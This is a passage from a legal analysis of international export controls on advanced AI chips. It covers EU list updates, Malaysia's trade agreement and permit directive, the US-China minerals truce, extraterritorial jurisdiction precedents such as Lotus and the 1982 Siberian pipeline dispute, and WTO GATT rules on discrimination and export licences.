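The European Commission wanted uniform controls, but the EU's dual-use regulation limits its power to add items. The Commission may update the control list in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international regimes, or under treaties. If Russia blocked an item at Wassenaar, member states would ordinarily have no such commitment.

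The member states worked around this. On 23 May 2025, they told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, also in their capacity as Wassenaar members. The Commission then added the items to the EU list in a new "500 series", which has no counterpart at Wassenaar. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that this was the Commission's first such step without international consensus since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

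The legal basis is open to question. The Commission can argue that the regulation requires a commitment by members of a regime, not a decision by the regime. But if any group of members can create a commitment outside Wassenaar's procedure, the words "as members of" do little to limit the Commission. Cyprus is another difficulty because it accepted the commitments but does not belong to Wassenaar. An exporter that needed a licence only because of a 500-series entry could raise these objections in court.

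The Commission's reading has political support. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can object to an update, and neither objected to the 2025 list. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) again described the extra commitments as ones made by members of Wassenaar in that capacity, and sought to extend the Commission's power to update the list by another five years.

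The 2025 update covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. A second update took effect on 20 November 2026, after the member states had accepted more commitments in April. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that it also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92 and their makers designed them for data centres. The results still differ from the American ones:

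| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | American entry 3A090? | EU list in 2025? | EU list now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 6.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,300 | 8.7 | Yes | No | No |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | No | No | No |

The gaming card falls under the American entry because its TPP is above 4,800. The EU list does not cover it, because it is below the general threshold and its maker did not design it for data centres. Neither list covers the H20, although BIS has restricted it by letter. The H20 only just misses the American entry, but its performance density is less than half the EU's minimum.

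The 2026 update also extends further into chip production, covering tools that deposit thin layers of molybdenum or ruthenium, four types of equipment used with EUV lithography, and two types of wafer-cleaning machine. For a government that wants to make its own AI chips, these controls may be more troublesome than those on finished chips.

A German reseller that ships H100s to Malaysia now needs authorisation from the German authorities as well as any American licence. Exporters can generally use a standing EU authorisation for shipments to nine trusted destinations, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. The EU's control list also determines which dual-use goods EU companies may not sell to Russia, so each new entry automatically extends that ban. Russia may have delayed the new entries by blocking controls at Wassenaar.

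Norway is outside the EU but normally copies the EU's export control list, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that it will adopt the latest changes. Such copying can spread controls quickly without an international agreement, but it also leaves exporters with several similar lists that treat the same chip differently.

### What Malaysia signed

The United States has also sought alignment with its export controls through trade deals. Under the US-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, Malaysia "shall" cooperate on controlling sensitive technology, align with unilateral American export controls, and keep its companies from undermining them.

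"Shall" is the usual treaty word for a legal duty. The clause also requires much more than Wassenaar does, because Wassenaar members agree to every new entry on the control list before adopting it, while Malaysia would align with controls that the United States writes alone and can change very quickly. In return, Malaysia received tariff concessions rather than a right to buy chips.

The duty applies only once the agreement is in force, and signing it did not bring it into force. The two governments must first notify each other in writing that they have completed their domestic procedures. Until then, international law requires a signatory only to refrain from defeating the agreement's object and purpose, which is a much weaker obligation than carrying out every clause.

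In February 2026, after the signing, the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Malaysia had agreed to the deal largely to reduce those tariffs, so it lost much of its reason to complete the procedures. Washington can still use other tariff laws to put pressure on Malaysia. But the alignment clause does not bind Malaysia unless the two governments have since exchanged the notices.

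Signing the clause also did not protect Malaysia from American controls. Thirteen months later, BIS extended its licence requirement to Malaysia. But even without a treaty duty, Malaysia has a practical reason to align with American policy, because BIS weighs a government's cooperation when it reviews licence applications.

### What Malaysia enforces

Malaysia had already begun to control the chips under its own law. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) reports that its trade ministry used the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to restrict trade in high-performance AI chips, through Directive No. 1/2025 of 14 July 2025. The ministry described the rule as covering chips of American origin. Anyone sending them out of Malaysia or through it needs a permit and must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

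The directive binds traders whether or not the agreement with the United States is in force. If the Singapore company in the running example wanted to move 200 of its 1,000 H100s from Malaysia to Thailand, it would need a Malaysian permit as well as American permission. A smuggler who moved chips through a Malaysian port would break Malaysian law, so local officers could act without enforcing a foreign regulation.

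The directive does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia. The Singapore company can rent all 1,000 H100s to the Chinese company without a permit, because no chip crosses the border. The only obstacle to that rental is section 744.24 of the American regulations.

Under the November 2026 disclosure plan that The Vanguard USA reported, officials could compare a data centre's declared chip imports with its power use to spot false declarations. A thousand H100s in ordinary servers draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, so an operator that declared only those chips but used 10 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

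Officials would also need customer records to find restricted rentals. The plan is only an announcement so far, so its details and penalties could change.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. In the Pax Silica Declaration, the signatories said they aim to build trusted supply chains, from minerals to data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

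The declaration is not legally binding. It states political aims and sets no common list of controlled chips, no deadline for new laws and no procedure for settling disputes. A signatory that let a Chinese company rent H100s would not breach a treaty, though it might annoy the US government.

The declaration gives its signatories no right to chips either. Singapore signed it in December 2025, and BIS put Singapore on the new licence list in November 2026. The American government was evidently willing to work with Singapore on supply chains while regarding it as a diversion risk. Signing might help a government argue for better treatment, but it doesn't entitle a company in Singapore to a licence.

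### Chips for investment in the Gulf

The deals with Gulf states are more concrete because the United States approved sales. In November 2025, it allowed two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to receive advanced chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwells, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). If these were B200s, with a TPP of 36,000 each, their combined TPP would be about 1.26 billion, equal to that of about 80,000 H100s.

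The UAE accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment. It also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. The Fudan analysis describes this as an exchange of computing power for capital and political alignment, in which other states can use American chips only on Washington's terms.

The parts of this bargain differ in legal force. A BIS licence and its conditions bind the companies involved, and BIS can revoke the licence or penalise a violation. A government's investment pledge is a political promise, so if the UAE invested half the promised amount, the United States would probably have no legal claim to the rest, though BIS could delay the next licence application. The UAE also lacks a firm guarantee, because its favourable status depends on American regulations that BIS can amend.

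BIS considered applying this approach worldwide. A draft reported in March 2026 would have let companies buy fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips with relatively few formalities, while larger purchases would probably have needed prior approval. A project with more than 200,000 chips would have required security assurances from the host government and matching investment in American AI. These details come from leaks, and the government withdrew the draft on 13 March without publishing it.

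Saif Khan, a national security official in the Biden administration, agreed that the draft could help limit the spread of the technology, but worried that its worldwide licence requirement looked more like a source of bargaining power over allies than a security measure. His criticism is serious because a host government's promise to keep out smugglers directly reduces the risk of diversion, while its investment in an American data centre does not. Investment may create shared interests and make the partner more reliable, but by that reasoning almost any payment would count as a security measure.

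Three days later, the Commerce Department opened the American AI Exports Program, which asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages that include chips, data storage, models and cybersecurity. The Commerce Secretary selects the groups in consultation with other departments. A government that buys a package may find it easier to deal with the US government, but the exporters still need any licence that BIS requires.

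### The truce between Washington and Beijing

China is in the strongest position to bargain over American controls because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and defence companies need. In December 2024, it retaliated against expanded American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

The next exchange led to a truce. In September 2025, BIS extended its controls on listed companies to their affiliates, including unlisted subsidiaries in which they owned at least 50%. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and agreed to de-escalate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that both governments shelved these measures.

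| Measure | Suspended since | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on listed companies' affiliates | November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | November 2025 | 27 January 2027 |

The wider truce also reduced tariffs and now runs until 10 January 2027. It has left China's general licensing system in place, so an American company still needs a Chinese licence to import gallium. China also still prohibits exports of dual-use items to American military users. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, interprets the latest extension as a pause in the restrictions aimed at the United States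 rather than an end to China's controls.

While the affiliates rule is suspended, a company's place on the Entity List does not automatically extend to an unlisted subsidiary in a third country, even if the company owns 60% of it. A supplier therefore does not need a licence to sell AI chips to that subsidiary unless another rule requires one. China's threat to withhold minerals has thus limited an American export control in a way that no trade tribunal has.

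But the limit is political, since neither government has to submit a dispute to a court, and each carried out its part through its own regulations, which it can change again. The truce also seems to cover only the measures the two governments named. They announced no general freeze on new American chip controls, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 appeared two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi again.

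### Beijing's response to the November rule

China's Ministry of Commerce objected on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, the ministry said the rule went against the leaders' understandings and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the ministry also complained that Washington had stretched the idea of national security and interfered in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

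The charge that the United States broke the truce is hard to assess because the leaders may have exchanged unpublished assurances. Under the published terms, the charge is weak because BIS kept the affiliates rule suspended, as promised, and restricted Chinese companies in a different way. Beijing can reasonably answer that a truce has little value if one side can replace each suspended control with a new one.

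In practice, China did not let the minerals ban resume. Xi told Trump at their meeting on 19 November that the two sides should manage unresolved differences constructively and avoid escalation. On 24 November, three days before the suspension of the ban was due to expire, the Commerce Ministry extended it for two months. A Chinese researcher quoted in the Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of goodwill. The extension also lets China use the same threat again in January, when the truce is due to expire.

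Washington also showed some restraint. CNA cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. He also suggested in a television interview that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The remark isn't binding, and BIS would still have to change its licensing policy to allow such sales.

Companies may have been more cautious than either government. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that the new American restrictions led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to suspend certain shipments to Chinese customers. The report doesn't name the companies, so it is hard to tell how much trade stopped or whether the restrictions required the suspensions.

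The two governments have since begun a separate dispute over tariffs. On 25 November, the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% tariff on China. China asked for talks the next day and reserved the right to respond.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They could extend the truce there, but the Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, having won them in the November elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted by NDTV, says the Democrats have signalled that they will press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on advanced AI chips. The MATCH Act is a particular danger to the truce because restrictions on chipmaking equipment would probably be a red line for Beijing, according to an Economist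 Intelligence Unit analyst who spoke to CNA.

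## Whether one state may control chips in another

China objected to the November 2026 rule on legal as well as commercial grounds. Its foreign ministry called the new restrictions "extraterritorial jurisdiction", according to Hoje Macau's *China acusa EUA de repressão tecnológica e ameaça com contramedidas* (2026). Extraterritorial jurisdiction is legal authority that a state claims over people, property or conduct outside its borders. International law permits some of it, but whether the United States may decide who uses chips that a Singapore company owns in Malaysia is much less clear.

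### Making rules and enforcing them

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 treats a state's power to make rules differently from its power to enforce them. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, agreed with Turkey on its president's casting vote.

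On enforcement, the Court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty allows it. American officials therefore may not search the Malaysian data centre or seize its H100s without Malaysia's consent.

The Court found no general ban on states making laws that apply to people, property and acts abroad. It left them "a wide measure of discretion" except where a specific rule forbids such a law. On this view, the United States could write a rule about chips in Malaysia and enforce it at home, for example by fining a company that has assets in New York.

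The permissive part of the *Lotus* judgment has lost much of its authority. The Court hardly needed it, because the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory. Governments now usually defend laws that reach conduct abroad by naming a recognised connection to that conduct. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) treats a genuine connection as a legal requirement. Under *Lotus*, the burden would be on Malaysia to find a rule that forbids the American control, whereas on the modern view the United States has to show its connection to the rental. The modern view fits current practice better, since the United States generally gives a ground for its claims of jurisdiction.

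### The recognised connections

Four connections matter for chips:

| Basis | What a state may regulate | Chip example | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct wholly or partly inside its borders | H100s leaving a Californian warehouse | General |
| Nationality | Its citizens and companies, wherever they act | Nvidia selling chips that are already in Taiwan | General |
| Protection of the state | Foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens its security or vital functions | A foreign company supplying chips for an attack on American defence networks | General, but the limits are unclear |
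| Effects | Foreign conduct with direct, substantial and foreseeable effects inside its borders | A foreign cartel raising chip prices in the United States | Contested, though growing in competition law |

A further basis, universal jurisdiction, covers piracy, genocide and a few other grave crimes. It has no application to ordinary chip sales.

The nationality of a company normally depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office. The ICJ relied on both criteria in its *Barcelona Traction* judgment of 1970, which concerned a state's right to bring claims on behalf of a company. If Microsoft incorporated a subsidiary in Malaysia to run a data centre, the subsidiary would be a Malaysian company. The United States often claims authority over foreign companies that Americans own or control, but other states have not generally accepted this.

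### The case for the foreign direct product rule

A defence of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to chips made abroad with American technology, has four premises:

1. A state may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad when it threatens the state's security.
2. Advanced chips in Chinese hands threaten American security. They could help China to develop weapons and improve military planning, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to pass civilian technology to the armed forces.
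3. American technology helped to make the chips, which connects the United States to them.
4. A licence requirement is a reasonable response, because BIS can still approve harmless sales.

Voetelink concludes that the protective principle can in theory justify the product rules, because the United States has based them at least partly on national security. But he considers AI development far removed from the principle's usual targets, such as espionage and counterfeiting, and he thinks the US government should explain its decisions better. By contrast, Conflict of Laws' *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* lists the product rules among the uses of American law that appear to violate customary international law.

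Whether the protective principle lets a state control chips in another depends largely on how direct a threat the principle requires. A 1965 American restatement of the law limited it to acts that states with developed legal systems generally treat as crimes. Selling a processor to a Shanghai company would fail that test. The 2018 restatement instead requires that the conduct be directed against the state's security. Supplying a missile programme might meet this condition, but it is hard to see how supplying an online shop would.

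American policy also makes it difficult to argue that all Chinese access to powerful chips threatens a vital interest. BIS will consider H200 sales to China. A Chinese company can rent H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, and Washington suspended its controls on listed companies' affiliates as part of a truce over minerals and tariffs. BIS can fairly answer that licences let it screen buyers and that it can supervise a data centre in Virginia, but this supports an interest in supervising Chinese customers, which is weaker than an interest in keeping the chips from them altogether.

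The premise about American technology adds little to the security argument. A chip that is dangerous because of what it can calculate would be just as dangerous if the foundry had used only Japanese tools. The American tools matter only if using them to make a chip gives the United States authority over it.

### Whether a chip can be American

During a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) argued that goods and technology have no nationality. The Communities knew of no rule that let a state claim authority over people abroad because of the goods or technology they held. They cited a Hong Kong judgment of 1953 and an Antwerp judgment of 1966 as evidence that American jurisdiction does not follow American goods once a ship has unloaded them in another country. Voetelink agrees that an object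 cannot have a nationality in this sense, even though he defends the product rules on other grounds.

The United States has a better argument based on consent. It could have refused to let a chipmaking tool leave the country, so it can presumably attach conditions to the sale. A foundry that dislikes the conditions can look for another supplier. Other governments attach similar conditions to arms exports. As Voetelink notes, states that wanted to send Leopard tanks to Ukraine in 2023 first needed authorisation from Germany, where the tanks were built.

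However, a condition binds only those who accept it. TSMC may have agreed to follow American rules when it bought its equipment, but a Singapore company that buys a finished server two sales later may not have agreed to them. The European Communities went further, arguing that a private contract cannot give a government regulatory power that international law denies it, and that a company cannot give up its home state's right to object. A broken promise may justify a lawsuit or an end to supplies, but it does not give the United States authority over every later owner.

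In *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions*, Nagel (2023) argues that American extraterritorial sanctions exceed the traditional grounds of territory, nationality and security, and proposes preventing evasion as a narrower ground for limited controls. This would justify controls on a trader who sends Nvidia chips through Malaysia to hide a sale to Shenzhen, but not on a British company that sells Taiwanese-made chips to an Egyptian company, because the product rule itself may be the only American restriction to evade.

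### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government was planning a 3,000-mile pipeline to Western Europe. It intended to rely partly on equipment and technology that Western European countries had acquired from the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982).

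Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies in June 1982. The new regulations restricted re-exports of American-made equipment, as earlier rules had done. They also covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, even when their goods contained nothing American, and foreign goods made with American technical data if the maker had promised to follow American export rules or paid royalties to an American company. The technical data provision expanded an early version of the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959.

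The European Communities answered that none of the recognised connections applied:

- **Territory.** The companies were acting in Europe.
- **Nationality.** Most of the subsidiaries were incorporated in Europe, so they were not American companies.
- **Protection of the state.** Washington had used its statutory power over foreign policy controls instead of its separate power over national security controls, so it had not even claimed that its security was at stake.
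- **Effects.** Selling pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union had no direct effect inside the United States.

European governments also told their companies to keep delivering. Britain invoked its Protection of Trading Interests Act, France ordered two companies to deliver, and West Germany formally asked its companies to do the same, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire*.

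One of the French companies was Dresser (France), a subsidiary of a Texan group. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) describes the American response when the company shipped three of its 21 compressors to the Soviet Union on 26 August 1982. Within two hours of the ship's departure, the Commerce Department requested an order barring the company from any transaction involving American exports, and obtained it that day. Twelve days later, the department narrowed the order to oil and gas. It took similar action against companies in Italy, Scotland and West Germany.

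Dresser argued that the United States had never before controlled goods made with technology that had left the country before the controls existed, unless the recipient had agreed to follow later rules. An American court refused its requests to block the order. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), however, an American-owned Dutch company cited the embargo as grounds for not delivering seismic equipment for the Soviet Union, and a Dutch court ordered it to deliver. The court found that the American rule could not be justified by nationality, protection of the state or effects.

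Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. In the radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had reached "substantial agreement" on trade with the Soviet Union. They would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, and strengthen existing controls on strategic goods. He did not concede that the sanctions had been unlawful. France said it was not a party to the agreement, according to Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of New York Times reports.

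The dispute is good evidence that states did not accept American authority over foreign companies based only on who owned them or what technology they used. It is weaker evidence on the protective principle, because the United States had acted on foreign policy grounds. BIS now cites national security, and Voetelink suggests that the United States may have learned to do so from its experience in 1982. But citing national security does not prove a threat, so the United States would still have to show why a particular kind of chip sale endangers it.

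### The Malaysian rental

If the 1,000 H100s are already in Malaysia and the rental to the Chinese company is new, BIS requires the Singapore company to get a licence, even though the company acts outside the United States and neither it nor its customer is American.

Territory and nationality therefore give the United States no authority over the rental. Effects inside the United States are also a poor basis for authority, because any harm there would depend on later decisions in China about how to use the results. The remaining basis is protection of the state, and its strength depends heavily on what the customer is doing. The American claim would be strong if the Chinese company were designing missiles, but weak if it were training a shopping assistant.

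Most cases will fall between these two. For example, a Chinese developer may rent chips in a third country to train a general-purpose model that anyone can use, including the army. Possible military use by somebody else is a weak reason for the United States to regulate a contract between two foreign companies abroad, so its claim to control the rental is doubtful unless it has evidence about the customer or the model.

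Section 744.24 has a much stronger basis in international law when it applies to new supplies than when it applies to chips that a foreign company already owns. If Nvidia sells the H100s to the Singapore company, the United States can regulate Nvidia as an American company, and it can regulate any shipment that leaves American territory. It may refuse the sale because of the planned customer. If the Singapore company received its chips before November 2026, it could also repeat Dresser's complaint that the United States had changed the rules after delivery.

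The European Communities suggested another test in 1982, asking the United States to weigh its interests against theirs based on where the conduct occurred, who was involved, how strong the other state's interest was and what the companies had reasonably expected. Nearly all these factors favour Malaysia and Singapore. But lawyers disagree about whether international law requires this balancing or encourages it as a courtesy between states.

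If the American claim is unlawful, Malaysia has the clearest ground for complaint, because the United States is regulating a business on Malaysian territory. Singapore could object on behalf of its company. Both could protest, as European governments did, but neither could easily take the United States to the International Court of Justice. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986, so it would have to consent to the case. Malaysia has also so far moved towards the American controls, and if it accepts American authority now, it can't easily complain about it later.

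### Why the operator complies

The Singapore company may obey the rule even if the United States had no right to make it. It may fear losing its American suppliers, as Kumar argues on Völkerrechtsblog. It also has an obligation under American law, which the United States can enforce when it is able to reach the company or its assets. The company's contract with its supplier may also require it to follow American export rules.

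The company has no corresponding duty under Malaysian law. Courts generally do not enforce another country's penal laws, and the European Communities pointed out that American courts apply the same principle, citing a Supreme Court judgment of 1888. BIS therefore couldn't simply ask a Malaysian court to collect a fine.

The reason for compliance also matters for customary law. A company may give up a Chinese customer to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, but that isn't evidence that Malaysia accepts American jurisdiction. Silence from governments is slightly stronger evidence of acceptance. Voetelink notes that recent product rules attracted little international criticism, but he does not think this settles whether they are lawful. Some governments may have stayed quiet because they supported the policy or received exemptions, and others because they feared losing access to chips.

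### Non-intervention and the Nicaraguan embargo

The principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought over American military and economic pressure. The United States had stopped aid, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar imports by 90% and imposed a general trade embargo.

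The Court held that the economic measures did not breach the principle of non-intervention. It reasoned that a state need not continue a trade relationship for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. The embargo did, however, breach a 1956 bilateral treaty of friendship and commerce. Customary law therefore does not oblige the United States to sell H100s to Malaysia, although a trade treaty might limit its freedom to refuse.

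The same reasoning protects part of the Entity List. If BIS lists the Singapore company and American suppliers stop serving it, the United States is withholding its own trade. The United States goes further when it forbids a Taiwanese company to supply the Singapore company, because that trade is between foreigners. The 1986 judgment did not address such measures, so it does not settle whether they are lawful.

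Pressure on the Malaysian government is a separate issue. BIS's warning of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion is meant to change their policies, but the Court did not treat even a full embargo as a breach of non-intervention, which suggests that a threat of trade restrictions would rarely be one. A demand that Malaysia end diplomatic relations with China or lose all access to chips would be much more likely to breach the rule.

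### Equality, development and science

Kumar also relies on sovereign equality and the right to development. The right to benefit from science would seem to fit compute even better, since researchers increasingly need it. These norms differ in legal force and in how much they would forbid:

| Norm | Is it binding? | What it could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention | Yes, on all states | Coercing Malaysia over a choice that is its own to make |
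| Sovereign equality | Yes, under the UN Charter | Treating Malaysia as legally subordinate, for example by sending inspectors without its consent |
| Right to development | The 1986 UN declaration is not | No particular refusal to sell chips |
| Right to benefit from science | Yes, for parties to a 1966 covenant | Possibly, blocking peaceful research without adequate reason |

Kumar objects that the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers without their consent. Sovereign equality gives states the same legal standing but does not require them to offer every other state the same terms of trade, so critics could fairly call the tiers unequal without showing that they breach the principle. The principle is a stronger reason for limiting jurisdiction, because Malaysia would not be the equal of the United States if American officials could govern Malaysian data centres at will.

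The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to one, with the United States voting against. Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes a similar right binding, but only on the African states that are parties to the charter. The charter could therefore give an African government duties towards its own people's development, but it would not require the United States to license chips for that country.

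Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, known as the right to science. The United States has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Germany is a party, so a German refusal to authorise the export of H100s to a foreign cancer institute could at least raise a question about compliance with Article 15. The covenant's monitoring committee said in 2020 that states should cooperate to reduce scientific inequality between countries, but its comments are not binding. The covenant also allows some limits on rights, and Article 15 does not mention a right to a particular machine.

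### Laws against foreign laws

A government that rejects another state's claim can pass a blocking law, which forbids or discourages companies on its territory from obeying the other state's rules. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 lets a minister prohibit compliance with foreign trade measures that damage British interests. The EU's 1996 blocking statute prohibits EU companies from complying with listed American laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, unless the European Commission authorises it. The statute does not list the EAR, so a German operator may refuse a Chinese customer because of section 744.24 without breaking EU blocking rules.

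Blocking laws can leave companies that depend on the American market with no safe choice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a German telephone company that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. The court held that the EU's ban on complying with certain American sanctions applied even if no American authority had ordered the company to act. But it also told the German court to consider whether voiding the termination would cause the company disproportionate economic losses.

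China introduced its own blocking rules in January 2021. They apply when a foreign law unjustifiably stops Chinese companies from trading normally with companies in third countries, a situation much like the Malaysian rental. The Commerce Ministry can prohibit compliance with the foreign law, and a Chinese company can sue a party whose compliance causes it a loss. If the ministry issued such an order against section 744.24, a Singapore operator with assets in China would have to choose between American penalties and a possible Chinese lawsuit.

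### China's claim over foreign-made goods

China has also made extraterritorial claims. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, in a 2026 report for a research network funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, note that China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers re-exports as well as exports. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry went further, announcing licence requirements for certain goods made outside China.

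One requirement covered listed foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese company sending a covered $1,000 magnet to Malaysia would have needed a Chinese licence if the magnet contained $1 worth of listed Chinese rare earths. The usual American threshold for controlled content is 10% or 25%, although BIS sets no minimum for some items. Another requirement covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American technology. The ministry also planned to review, case by case, any exports for making the most advanced chips.

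China suspended these requirements before the parts on foreign-made goods took effect, but announcing them still weakens its objections. China cannot easily argue that goods have no nationality while claiming authority over a Japanese magnet because it contains Chinese materials. It could present its rules as a response to American conduct, but that would not fully explain why the licence requirement extended to trade between Japan and Malaysia, neither of which was responsible for the American controls.

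The United States has a similar problem, because its trade representative condemned the Chinese rules as an attempt to seize power over global supply chains, which is close to what China says about the American rules. The European Communities made the same kind of comparison in 1982. They pointed out that American law discouraged companies in the United States from joining foreign boycotts, while the American pipeline rules forced European companies to join an American boycott.

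Two powerful states making similar claims do not create a general right to control foreign-made goods. Each government rejects the other's version, so neither claim has the acceptance that customary law requires. Their conduct weakens their arguments against each other, but it does not weaken the arguments of a third country that makes no such claim. Malaysia's directive on AI chips, for example, applies only to goods that leave Malaysia or pass through it.

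## World Trade Organization rules and the security exception

Under customary law, a state can stop selling to another at any time unless it has promised otherwise. Most states that trade in chips have made such a promise in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods. The United States, China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore are all WTO members. The GATT generally forbids members to restrict exports or to favour trade with one member over another, but it also lets them protect their essential security interests.

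WTO panels decide disputes between members, but none has ruled on AI chips, so the arguments rely on cases about other goods. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) considers it a close question whether the American controls on China break the rules. The argument that the controls restrict exports is stronger than Jaffe suggests, and the outcome depends mainly on the security exception.

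### Equal treatment under Article I

Article I of the GATT requires most-favoured-nation treatment. If a member gives an advantage to goods bound for one country, it must "immediately and unconditionally" give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member. The duty covers the rules and formalities of exporting as well as importing. Despite its name, the rule is meant to prevent favouritism among countries. Jaffe's article mistakenly states three times that Article I bars most-favoured-nation treatment, although his analysis applies the rule correctly.

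A supplier can send H100s to a German company without a licence but needs one to send the same chips to a Malaysian company. The exemption is an advantage, and the chips are identical, so Malaysia has a simple claim under Article I. China can make the same argument about BIS's review policies, which presume approval for some destinations and denial for others.

Jaffe doubts that such a claim would succeed, mainly because no tribunal has applied Article I to security-based export controls. South Korea came close to testing this in 2019, when it complained that Japan had stopped allowing bulk licences for shipments of three chipmaking chemicals to Korea while still allowing them for other countries. According to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*, Korea later requested a panel but withdrew the complaint in March 2023 without a ruling.

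Jaffe also points out that the United States, the EU and Japan did not rely on Article I when they challenged China's limits on rare-earth exports. That is weak evidence, because China's quotas applied to exports to every country and so gave little basis for a discrimination claim.

His better argument is that CoCom's members treated communist countries differently for decades with few complaints. CoCom began in 1949, two years after governments signed the GATT. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can guide the interpretation of a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. But governments may have tolerated these controls because they thought the security exception covered them, in which case their tolerance would not show that the controls were consistent with Article I itself.

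### Licences as export restrictions

Article XI forbids members to restrict exports through quotas, "export licences or other measures". It exempts duties, taxes and other charges, and allows a few narrow exceptions, such as temporary limits to relieve critical shortages. The United States could argue that "export licences" means only licences that divide a quota among exporters, because the article was meant to replace quotas with tariffs. Three cases suggest a broader meaning.

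In *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the European Economic Community challenged measures that Japan had taken after a chip agreement with the United States. Japan's government monitored export prices, pressed companies not to sell below cost, and took up to three months to issue some export licences. The panel held that the pressure was a restriction even though it was not legally binding, and that the delays were a restriction because the licensing was not automatic. Japan was controlling prices rather than quantities, and the finding on delays did not depend on a quota. Jaffe nevertheless treats the licences as part of a quota system, which would help the American argument.

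In *India – Quantitative Restrictions* (1999), the United States complained about Indian import licences that officials could refuse, and the panel held that discretionary licensing is by its nature a restriction. Article XI uses the same wording for imports and exports, so American officials would have to explain why a principle the United States relied on against India does not apply to their own export licences.

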